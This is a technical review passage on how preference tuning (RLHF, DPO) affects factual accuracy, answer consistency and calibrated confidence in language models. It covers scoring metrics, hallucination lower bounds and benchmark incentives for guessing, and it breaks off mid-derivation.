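# Factual accuracy, consistency and calibrated uncertainty in language models after RLHF and DPO

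## What preference tuning does, and how accuracy, consistency and confidence are measured

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for each possible next token. Preference tuning is a stage of training that adjusts those probabilities using judgments about which of two answers is better. Its two main forms are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO). Much of chat assistants' usefulness, and often some of their accuracy, comes from this stage. But they still state falsehoods, answer the same question differently in different sessions, and sound more confident than their accuracy justifies. Preference tuning could plausibly cause any of these faults, fix it, or have no effect on it. Finding out which requires knowing what the training rewards and what the usual measurements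 capture.

### From predicting text to preferring answers

Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of text, adjusting it to give high probability to each token given the tokens before it. The result is a base model. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, write the probability of a whole passage as the product of these token probabilities. They note that the training goal has stayed the same while models have grown from billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to hundreds of billions.

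The Forth Bridge, the railway bridge near Edinburgh, opened in 1890. A base model asked for the year may complete the question correctly. It may also add a second quiz question, since the web is full of quizzes, or give 1889, since text about the last months of construction mentions that year. The pretraining objective rewards likely text, which is only sometimes true. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this mismatch with a misconception that half of all people hold. A model ought to have information about the misconception, but nobody wants it to assert the misconception in half of its answers.

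Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. People write good answers to sample prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. After SFT, the model responds to a question about a bridge with an answer instead of another question. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI set the pattern in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), when they turned the base model GPT-3 into an assistant, InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and used roughly 13,000 prompts at this stage.

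The next step is to collect human preferences, since it is often easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an excellent one. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces the idea of learning from such choices to economics, philosophy and optimal control. Ouyang and colleagues asked their labelers to rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons, so 33,000 prompts produced many times that number of comparisons. Any two labelers agreed on about 73% of comparisons.

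Each comparison records which answer the labeler preferred, but not why. Suppose one answer to the bridge question is just the correct year, 1890, and the other is a well-written paragraph that gives 1889. A labeler who does not look up the date may well pick the paragraph. Ouyang and colleagues also told labelers to prioritize helpfulness when producing training data, and to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation. So even if labelers followed their instructions, the preferences used to train InstructGPT were not primarily judgments of truth.

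To train on these choices, developers need a formula that connects them to a score. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that every answer has a hidden reward, r, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises that chance to 73%, two points to 88%, and three points to 95%. Adding ten points to both rewards leaves the chances unchanged, so a reward has no natural zero. It measures how well an answer compares with other answers according to the judges, and cannot be read as the probability that the answer is true.

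RLHF uses the formula in two steps. Developers first train a reward model, a second network that scores any answer, by making its score differences fit the recorded choices. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues predicted the choices of the labelers they had learned from 72% of the time and those of other labelers 70% of the time, which is close to how often the labelers agreed among themselves. The assistant then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The quantity it maximizes is

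average reward − β × KL(tuned model ‖ reference model)

The reference model is normally the model after SFT. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the tuned model has drifted from it. It is the average, over answers the tuned model produces, of the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one. The number β sets how strongly drift is penalized. If tuning has raised an answer's probability from 10% to 80% and β is 0.1, the penalty reduces that answer's reward by 0.1 × ln 8, or about 0.21 points. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is only reliable on answers like those it learned from, and without a penalty the assistant can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. Neither reason concerns truth or calibration, though the penalty could protect both if the reference model was already accurate and well calibrated.

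DPO pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the known best solution to the RLHF objective and used it to express the reward in terms of probabilities. An answer's reward equals β times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the best model and its probability under the reference model, plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The shared term cancels because Bradley–Terry depends only on the difference between two answers' rewards. DPO can therefore train directly on the assistant's own probabilities. It makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, measured against the reference model, and adjusts most on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Standard DPO learns from a fixed collection of pairs, while RLHF keeps generating new answers, so the two methods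 can produce different models in practice despite sharing an objective.

Most current assistants are trained further after preference tuning. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented model of that name, describes applying SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer (to a mathematics problem, say) without using preferences. It reports gains at each stage. Developers also increasingly use AI systems instead of human labelers to compare responses. All of this makes it harder to attribute any change to preference tuning. The difference between a base model and the released assistant reflects several kinds of training, and only a comparison of the model just before and just after RLHF or DPO isolates the effect of preference tuning.

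### Three faults in the answer to one question

Suppose someone puts the bridge question to an assistant in ten separate sessions.

The assistant might answer 1889 all ten times, each time saying it is about 30% sure. Those answers are false but perfectly consistent, and its confidence is well calibrated if three in ten of all the answers it gives at 30% confidence are right. Or it might answer 1890 six times, 1889 three times, and once 1964, when the neighboring road bridge opened. These answers are inconsistent, but its confidence could still be well calibrated if it assigned 60% to 1890, 30% to 1889 and 10% to 1964. Or it might answer 1890 every time at 50% confidence, although 95% of the answers it gives at that confidence are correct. Then the answer is true and consistent, but the assistant is badly underconfident.

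Inaccuracy, inconsistency and miscalibration can each occur without the others, and fixing one may not help the others or may even make them worse. Chat software normally picks each token at random in proportion to the model's probabilities. A model that gives 1890 a well-calibrated 60% probability when asked for a year will therefore give different answers in different sessions. Training that raised the probability of 1890 to 99% would make the answers agree whether or not 1890 was correct, but if it was wrong, the model would be badly overconfident. A milder fix is to have the software always pick the most likely token. This leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, though rewording the question can still produce a different year.

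Here, consistency means that factual answers stay the same across runs, wordings and sessions. It is measured as the share of pairs of runs that give materially the same answer. In the mixed case above, ten runs make 45 pairs, of which 18 agree, so the score is 40%. Research on summarization often uses "factual consistency" differently, to mean that a text agrees with its source document, so a consistent summary can repeat the source's errors. Ouyang and colleagues measured something similar and found that, on tasks where the answer should contain only what the input contains, GPT-3 made up information 41% of the time and InstructGPT 21%. They tested truth about the world separately, with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

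Accuracy is measured by comparing answers with known facts, but a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. Suppose two assistants each answer 60% of questions correctly. The first is wrong on the remaining 40%, while the second is wrong on 10% and abstains on 30%. They have the same accuracy, but the difference is large for anyone relying on their answers. TruthfulQA has raters judge truthfulness and informativeness separately, because a response like "I have no comment" is never false but isn't useful.

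### Where a confidence figure comes from

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard definition of calibration: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct, and the same should hold at every other confidence level. Calibration is a property of many answers together, so nobody can tell from the single reply "1890, and I'm 80% sure" whether the 80% was right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, add that a model which always reports 70% and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though its reported confidence doesn't help anyone tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

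Checking any of this requires a confidence for each answer. Language models provide it in three forms, which can differ for the same answer.

A language model assigns a probability to each token it generates, and the product of these is the probability of the whole answer. This works well as a measure of confidence on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is one letter. On open questions, long answers get low probabilities just because they are long. Ten tokens at 90% each multiply to 35%, for example. Researchers often correct for this by taking a per-token average (a geometric mean). Probability is also split between different wordings of the same claim, such as "1890", "It opened in 1890" and "March 1890", so a low probability for any one of them is a poor measure of how sure the model is of the year.

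Stated confidence is a number or level that the model writes when someone asks how sure it is. It can be collected for almost any task without access to the model's internals. But the model generates "90%" as it generates any other text, and the figure need not match the probability it assigned to the answer. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six recent models for confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 and found that each model's three most common numbers, mostly figures like 90, 95 and 100, made up between 78% and 92% of its replies.

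The remaining way a model expresses confidence is through its behavior, when it hedges with phrases such as "probably" or "I think", or abstains. These are the signals ordinary readers see, and they are the hardest to score because there is no agreed percentage for a phrase like "I think". If a model hedges on every answer or on none, readers can't use its hedging to tell which answers are less certain.

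Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense rightly argue that the three are not interchangeable. A model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. A study that finds worse calibration in the token probabilities therefore has not shown that users get worse advice about when to trust an answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also distinguish two sources of doubt that the usual scores combine. Someone who asks when "the bridge over the Forth" opened might mean the railway bridge or the road bridge, and more training cannot settle which. Doubt about whether the railway bridge opened in 1889 or 1890 comes from missing knowledge, and looking up the date resolves it.

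### Scoring confidence

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the most common score. It sorts answers into groups by confidence, usually ten or so groups of equal width, finds the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of answers that were right, and averages the gaps with larger groups counting for more:

ECE = sum over groups of (answers in the group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

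The Brier score, which is calculated without the grouping, is the average squared difference between each answer's confidence and its outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better for both scores.

Suppose a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and six are right. All ten fall in one confidence group, so the ECE is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. The squared error is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 for each right answer and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 for each wrong one, and the average over all ten is the Brier score, 0.33. If the model had given the same answers at 60% confidence, the ECE would be 0 and the Brier score 0.24.

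A model that assigns 60% confidence to all ten answers and gets six right has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help separate the right answers from the wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model can push its ECE toward zero by reporting its overall accuracy every time. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes that where accuracy is high, uniformly high confidence also gets a deceptively good score. For example, a model that is right 97% of the time and always reports 99% has an ECE of 0.02, even though it cannot flag its mistakes.

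ECE also depends on where the groups begin and end. If a model gives five answers at 65% confidence, four of them right, and five at 75%, three of them right, its confidence is off by 15 percentage points in both sets, and the more confident set is less accurate. When all ten answers fall in one group running from 60% to 80%, average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so ECE is 0. Splitting the group at 70% raises ECE to 0.15. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) describes how opposite errors cancel inside a group, and the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states that the grouped figure can be arbitrarily far from the true calibration error.

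The problem is worse with stated confidence, because so many answers are given one of a few round numbers. Using the same GPT-5.2 answers and confidences on a multiple-choice knowledge test, Dai and Wang got an ECE of 0.082 with ten groups, 0.102 with twenty, and 0.051 with ten groups of equal size. If two studies report ECEs of 0.05 and 0.10, the difference may come from how they grouped the answers, so a comparison deserves much weight only if both use the same grouping.

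The Brier score does not have this weakness and, unlike ECE, it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that reporting the true probability always gets the best expected score. For example, if an answer has a 60% chance of being right and the model reports p, the expected Brier score is 0.24 + (p − 0.6)², which is lowest only at p = 0.6. Developers can train a model directly on a proper scoring rule. The logarithmic loss used in next-token prediction is also proper, since, as Guo and colleagues note, only the true probabilities minimize it in expectation. In pretraining, however, these are the probabilities of text, not of facts. The RLHF objective is not a proper scoring rule for whether answers are correct, which is the main reason to suspect that it harms calibration.

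*A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) also gives a general form for splitting any proper score into parts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) uses a version in which the Brier score is the calibration error, plus the unpredictability of the outcomes, minus refinement, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. With six right out of ten, the unpredictability term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The model that reports 60% for every answer has no calibration error and no refinement, so it scores 0.24. To do better, it would have to report higher confidence, on average, when it is right than when it is wrong.

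AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only this separating. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The level of confidence makes no difference to it, so a model that inflates every figure by the same amount keeps its AUROC. Here are four ways of attaching confidence to the same ten answers, with ECE taken over ten equal-width groups:

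| Confidence attached to ten answers, six of them right | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 60% on all | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80% on five (four right), 40% on five (two right) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 95% on the six right, 85% on the four wrong | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

The last row has the worst ECE of the four and would badly mislead a user who took its confidence numbers at face value. It would also be the most useful row to someone who knew to discard every answer with confidence below 90%. A system that decides when to abstain needs confidence scores that rank correct answers above wrong ones, while a person deciding whether to act on "85% sure" needs calibration.

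The Brier score depends on both accuracy and calibration, and tuning usually changes accuracy, so a before-and-after study that reports only the Brier score cannot show whether tuning helped or hurt calibration. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence has a Brier score of 0.24. If tuning makes it right 90% of the time and it then always reports 100% confidence, its score improves to 0.10 because it is more accurate, even though its calibration gap rises from 0 to 0.10.

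Developers of most commercial models don't publish even a flawed calibration score. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found results on dozens of benchmarks but no calibration figure. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 did include one. Since then, the evidence on released models has come largely from outside researchers, who often have access only to the generated text.

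## Theory: why factual errors arise in pretraining and survive accuracy-based grading

Some of an assistant's factual errors originate before preference tuning. Pretraining teaches a base model to produce likely text, which is full of specific claims, such as birthdays, that nobody could work out from the rest of the text. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a base model that closely matches its training text must get some of these claims wrong, and that counting facts in the training data can estimate how many. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the theorem to cover questions and abstentions. They also proposed that the errors survive later training because most tests of language models give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, so a model that guesses scores higher than one that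 abstains.

### Facts that the training text mentions once

Pretraining optimizes prediction, and the resulting model then uses the same probabilities to write. Kalai and Vempala illustrate how this can produce falsehoods with a sentence reporting that a named person ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is working well, but a program that composes such sentences from scratch will almost always write falsehoods, however natural they sound.

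The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, meaning facts that no rule connects to anything else in the training data, such as a person's birthday. The answer to a sum is not arbitrary, because a model can learn the rules of arithmetic, and Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for errors in such answers.

The estimate of how often a base model will write about birthdays it has never seen comes from a method that I. J. Good published in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 birthday statements, and 200 of these are about people whose birthdays appear nowhere else in the data. If we choose one of the 1,000 at random and treat it as the last to arrive, there is a 20% chance that it was new information. So about 20% of further birthday statements from the same source should also be about people whose birthdays have not yet appeared. A model that imitates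 the source will write such statements at about the same rate, and nearly all of them will be wrong because the model has no information about those dates.

This 20% is a share of statements. If the other 800 statements are all about the same 50 celebrities, 80% of the people appear only once, but the estimate is still 20%. The errors concern people whose birthdays are missing from the data. A model can memorize the birthdays of the 200 people mentioned once, so it need not get those wrong.

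With 99% probability over the choice of training data, and on the assumption that no unseen claim is much likelier than the others, the theorem gives

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. The last term is tiny for a modern training set. The third is tiny for sandwich sentences, which can be false in an enormous number of ways. For birthdays, though, there are only 364 falsehoods per fact, so that term is 300/364, or 0.82, and the bound says almost nothing.

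Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if the claims it generates with a given probability are, on average, equally common in its training source. The usual definition instead compares a model's confidence with how often it is right. A model that invents dates for unlisted birthdays as often as the source reports new ones can be perfectly calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense. By the same definition, a model that always writes "I don't know" is badly miscalibrated, even if every confidence figure it gives is accurate. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a model must generate falsehoods if its stated confidence is accurate.

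### From writing valid text to recognizing it

Kalai and Vempala's theorem covers only arbitrary facts that a model writes without a prompt. Kalai and colleagues show more generally that a model's errors in writing are tied to its errors in the simpler task of telling valid text from invalid text.

1. Divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assume that the training text contains only valid ones.
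2. Set up a quiz in which half the items come from the training text's distribution and half are errors picked at random, with every error equally likely.
3. Let the base model take the quiz. If it gives a text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, count that as the answer "valid". Otherwise count it as "error".
4. Compare the model's mistakes on the quiz with the errors it makes when it writes.

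One of the two kinds of mistake the model can make on the quiz is accepting a falsehood. Each falsehood makes up 1/(2|E|) of the quiz, but the model writes each one it accepts with probability above 1/|E|. An accepted falsehood therefore adds at least twice as much to the writing error as to the quiz error.

It may also reject valid texts. Suppose these make up 30% of the training text, and therefore 15% of the quiz. About 30% of a calibrated model's own writing then falls below the threshold. Valid texts can fill very little of that 30%, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E| and there are far fewer of them than errors. Nearly all of that 30% must therefore be false, so the writing error is again about double the quiz error.

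Adding the two together gives

error rate ≥ 2 × (quiz error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

A model that cannot tell valid texts from invalid ones has a quiz error rate of 50%. The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the share of the model's writing that lies above the threshold and the share of the training text that does.

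Ignoring abstention, a model whose training data never includes one person's birthday might give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one, and its quiz error rate is 50%. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate, 364/365, is also 99.7%.

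Pretraining tends to make δ small. If a model puts too much or too little probability on texts above the threshold, rescaling those probabilities would lower its training loss. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is the slope of the loss under this rescaling, so it is zero if training reaches a minimum. This is a weak kind of calibration because it involves only one threshold, and even a model that has learned nothing satisfies it if it gives every text the same probability.

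The quiz argument also yields a sharper result on facts seen once. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the paper published in *Nature*, state it for N training examples. For birthdays, again with 99% probability, it is

error rate ≥ share of examples seen once − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If 20% of a billion birthday examples appear exactly once and δ is zero, the error rate must be at least 19%. This lower bound falls to about 8% with a million examples and disappears with ten thousand, so the paper's figure of "at least 20%" applies only to very large training sets. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that memorizes every fact in the data and guesses evenly about the rest. Its error rate is no higher than roughly the share of examples that appear once.

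The newer theorem also covers training data that includes "I don't know". Cleaning the data and adding plenty of abstentions doesn't solve the problem for a calibrated base model, because the model abstains about as often as abstentions appear in its training text, which may be much less often than it lacks the answer.

The quiz also accounts for errors unrelated to rare facts, since anything that makes valid text hard to recognize makes it hard to write. One cause is a model poorly suited to the task. DeepSeek-V3, which processes tokens instead of letters, counted either two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, correctly counts one.

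The same explanation has to cover invented references to books and articles, a notorious kind of hallucination. Publications usually appear in several places, such as author pages and library indexes, so few of them should appear only once in the training data. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. That is plausible, but it gives no estimate of how often a model will invent a reference.

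### How much of this carries over to real models

The bound concerns base models, and Kalai and colleagues state that hallucination is inevitable only for such models. A program that answers from a database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else, makes no errors. The bound allows this because the program's δ is large.

Miscalibration reduces the lower bound on a model's error rate, but not necessarily the error rate itself. Suppose a model answers "1 March" with certainty whenever it doesn't know someone's birthday. Its δ is 1, so the lower bound falls to zero, but the model is still wrong nearly every time. If preference tuning damages this kind of calibration, the error rate could fall, but the theory doesn't guarantee that it will.

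The theorem doesn't give an error rate for any real model either. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) points out that simple statistics of the training data could provide an estimate, as long as the model is well enough calibrated. That estimate would require counts of repeated facts for each subject, and a released assistant may no longer be calibrated enough. Real training text also contains errors, and people ask questions that differ from it. Both should push the error rate above the idealized floor.

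Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on small bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. They trained the models on 10,000 film records, each listing two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They controlled the share of records that appeared only once by changing how often records repeated. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration rose too, which is why the bound permits a hallucination rate below the share of facts seen once.

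They then fine-tuned four older language models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies. As before, the models hallucinated less when fewer facts appeared only once in training. They also deliberately worsened calibration by repeating some training examples. For the smaller T5, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucinations by roughly 40%, though accuracy on direct questions stopped improving. In the GPT-2 models, the same late repetition increased hallucinations, while early repetition reduced them by 8–10%. So the effect of added miscalibration depends on how it is introduced, as we would expect from the "1 March" model.

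Miao and Kearns use the bound as a guide without fitting its exact coefficients, which varied a good deal between models. Kalai and Vempala themselves reviewed the paper for the journal that published it. The paper is good evidence that rare facts cause errors in small models trained on controlled data, but the size of the effect in a modern assistant is still an open question.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

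Later training could teach a model to abstain when it lacks a fact, but released models often guess anyway. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues begin their explanation with how benchmarks score answers. Accuracy scoring gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including an abstention. An answer with probability p of being right therefore has an expected score of p, while abstaining always scores 0, so any guess with some chance of being right is better than abstaining. They prove that this holds whatever the test-taker believes about the answers. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's page on the research, gives the example of an unknown birthday, for which a random date has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point.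 Web search does not change the incentive, because a guess is still the best choice whenever the search finds nothing.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten influential benchmarks and finds that nine give no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, an AI grader scores responses on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, "I don't know" could still get a 3 or 4 as an unhelpful response, while a fair answer containing factual errors could get a 5 or 6.

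This proves that guessing maximizes an accuracy score. There is less evidence that accuracy scores make released models guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose their data, algorithms and final models with benchmark results in view. This is very likely true, but they do not measure how much guessing it causes. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the paper, Vempala goes further and blames post-training itself, which he says penalizes "I don't know" as heavily as an error. That follows if a program awards 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise during reinforcement learning. In RLHF, the reward comes from a model of people's preferences, so the reward for an honest "I don't know" depends on how people judge that answer.

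### Making errors cost something

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how much an error costs. Each question would come with a confidence threshold t, and the instruction to answer only above it. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected score of an answer that has probability p of being right is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 75% means a penalty of 3 points. (The preprint misprints this as 2, and the *Nature* version corrects it.) A model that is 60% sure then expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and should abstain, although accuracy scoring would reward it for guessing.

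| Stated threshold | Penalty for an error | Expected score when 60% sure | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (accuracy scoring) | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea that several school and university entrance exams have used. The new parts are stating the penalty in the question and adding it to benchmarks that developers already compete on, instead of creating another specialist test. Kalai and colleagues argue that if the threshold is hidden, developers will disagree about what it should be, because a model that abstains often and one that rarely abstains will score best under different thresholds. If the threshold is stated, one model can do well at every threshold by adjusting how often it abstains, which they call behavioral calibration. The model doesn't have to report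 its confidence, and testers can check behavioral calibration by comparing right and wrong answers across thresholds. Developers could also use this score as a reward in training.

OpenAI's own results show how much the scoring rule matters. The company published figures for two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Here they are with a one-point penalty applied:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy score | Score with a one-point penalty |
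|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 |
| Always abstaining | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

By accuracy, o4-mini is slightly ahead of gpt-5-thinking-mini, but any penalty above about 0.04 points per error reverses the order. With a one-point penalty, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score better by never answering, because it is right on only 46% of the questions it attempts. It abstains far more often than o4-mini, but still not often enough for that penalty.

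The *Nature* version reports a rerun that helps explain the difference. With no scoring rule stated, GPT-5-mini answered about 37% of the questions and got 16.0% of the total right, against 20.6% for o4-mini. When the question stated that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini answered nearly everything and got 21.8% right, while o4-mini got 20.2%. Only about 9% of GPT-5-mini's additional answers were right, compared with 43% of those it gave without the rule, so it had mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong. The comparison is less informative about whether benchmarks cause guessing, since the models differ in many other ways. OpenAI's release of the newer model despite its slightly lower accuracy is some evidence against a strong form of that claim.

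Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple remedy on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. This reduced errors but also lowered all four models' accuracy, by between 3 and 13 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a one-point penalty for errors, the remedy improved every model's score, whether or not the question mentioned the penalty.

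Even without the remedy, explaining the penalty in the prompt raised GPT-5's penalized score from 0.05 to 0.18 per question and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But the models adjusted only partly to the stakes. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the remedy, which means they answered too many questions instead of abstaining.

The paper also reports that the remedy raised accuracy slightly when the stated penalty was zero. At that setting, however, the model picked the better of its two answers when they disagreed instead of abstaining, so the gain shows the value of a second attempt and is not evidence about abstention.

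### Would people accept a model that abstains?

Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, argues in Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* that confidence thresholds would reduce hallucinations but ruin ChatGPT as a product. According to Briefly's *Fixing Hallucinations Would Destroy ChatGPT, Expert Finds*, which summarizes the essay, Xing expects that users would soon leave if ChatGPT answered "I don't know" even 30% of the time, and that the extra computing could be expensive.

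The cost objection is partly right, because the remedy that Kalai and colleagues tested calls the model three times instead of once. A model that had learned when to abstain would not need the extra calls. The prediction about users is harder to assess. A 52% abstention rate on SimpleQA probably overstates what people would see in everyday use, because the benchmark's questions are about obscure facts, such as the years in which a nineteenth-century politician was vice president. But people used to always getting an answer may well prefer a confident guess, and a company that depends on their business has a reason to provide one.

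The proposal by Kalai and colleagues accommodates such users because its confidence threshold can vary. At a threshold of zero, the model gives its best guess, and a higher threshold suits questions where mistakes are dangerous. They contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym, which does little harm, with a false claim about how much weight an elevator can carry.

That works when the model is told the threshold, but Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state one. A model could learn to obey thresholds in benchmark questions and still guess in ordinary conversation. They suggest that tests with unstated penalties suited to each situation could measure whether a model recognizes how serious an error would be, but they acknowledge that different harms are hard to quantify. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a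 wrong one, but they don't specify how far apart these are, so someone still has to choose a default threshold.

They also say that classing responses only as right, wrong or abstaining is a deliberate simplification. People also deal with doubt by hedging, leaving out an uncertain detail or asking what the question means. "Probably 1890" might satisfy a user who would be annoyed by "I don't know", but under the proposed score it must count as either an answer or an abstention.

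## Theory: what the RLHF and DPO objectives do to a model's probabilities

Pretraining pushes a base model toward calibration, because correcting miscalibrated probabilities lowers its training loss. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, argue that the same pressure applies to the model's confidence in the meaning of its answers, as long as the model can learn to predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. This argument doesn't cover RLHF and DPO, which train for a different goal. A model could still be well calibrated after either one, but the theory gives no reason to expect it. The RLHF objective has an exact solution, which shows how preference tuning shifts the model's probabilities.

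### The probabilities that maximize the RLHF objective

RLHF maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. Both are averages over the tuned model's answers, so the objective is the average of

r(y) − β × ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

where π(y) is the tuned model's probability for answer y and π_ref(y) is the reference model's. Rafailov and colleagues find the best π as follows:

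1. Divide by −β. The task is now to minimize the average of ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) − r(y)/β.
2. Combine the two terms into ln(π(y) / (π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β))). The product π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) doesn't add up to 1 over all answers, so divide it by its total, Z, to get a proper probability distribution, π*.
3. The quantity to minimize is now KL(π ‖ π*) − ln Z. The tuned model has no influence on Z, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best model is therefore π* itself.

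Written out, it is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula with Lagrange multipliers and describes it as an exponential tilt of the original model. With β = 0.1, a one-point lead in reward multiplies an answer's odds against another by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the same lead means only that 73% of raters prefer the higher-scoring answer.

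DPO reaches the same optimum by a different route. Its loss for a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l is

loss = −ln σ( β ln(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − β ln(π(l)/π_ref(l)) )

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) turns any number into a probability. The σ term is a prediction of how likely a rater is to prefer w. Before training, the model and the reference are identical, so the prediction is 50% and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. The logarithmic loss is a proper scoring rule, so if 80% of raters prefer w, the average loss is lowest when the prediction is 80%. That requires the expression in brackets to equal ln 4, or 1.39. With β = 0.1, the odds between the two answers must then shift by a factor of 4¹⁰, which is about a million.

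So DPO trains a calibrated prediction of what raters will choose, but the model writes its answers using probabilities far more extreme than that prediction.

### From a majority to near-certainty

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, state the result in terms of raters. If a share p of them prefers answer A to answer B, the best RLHF or DPO model multiplies A's reference probability by p^(1/β) and B's by (1 − p)^(1/β), then rescales the two to add up to 1. The proof takes two steps. A reward model that fits the raters perfectly has a reward gap of ln(p/(1 − p)), and the closed-form optimum divides that gap by β. In terms of odds,

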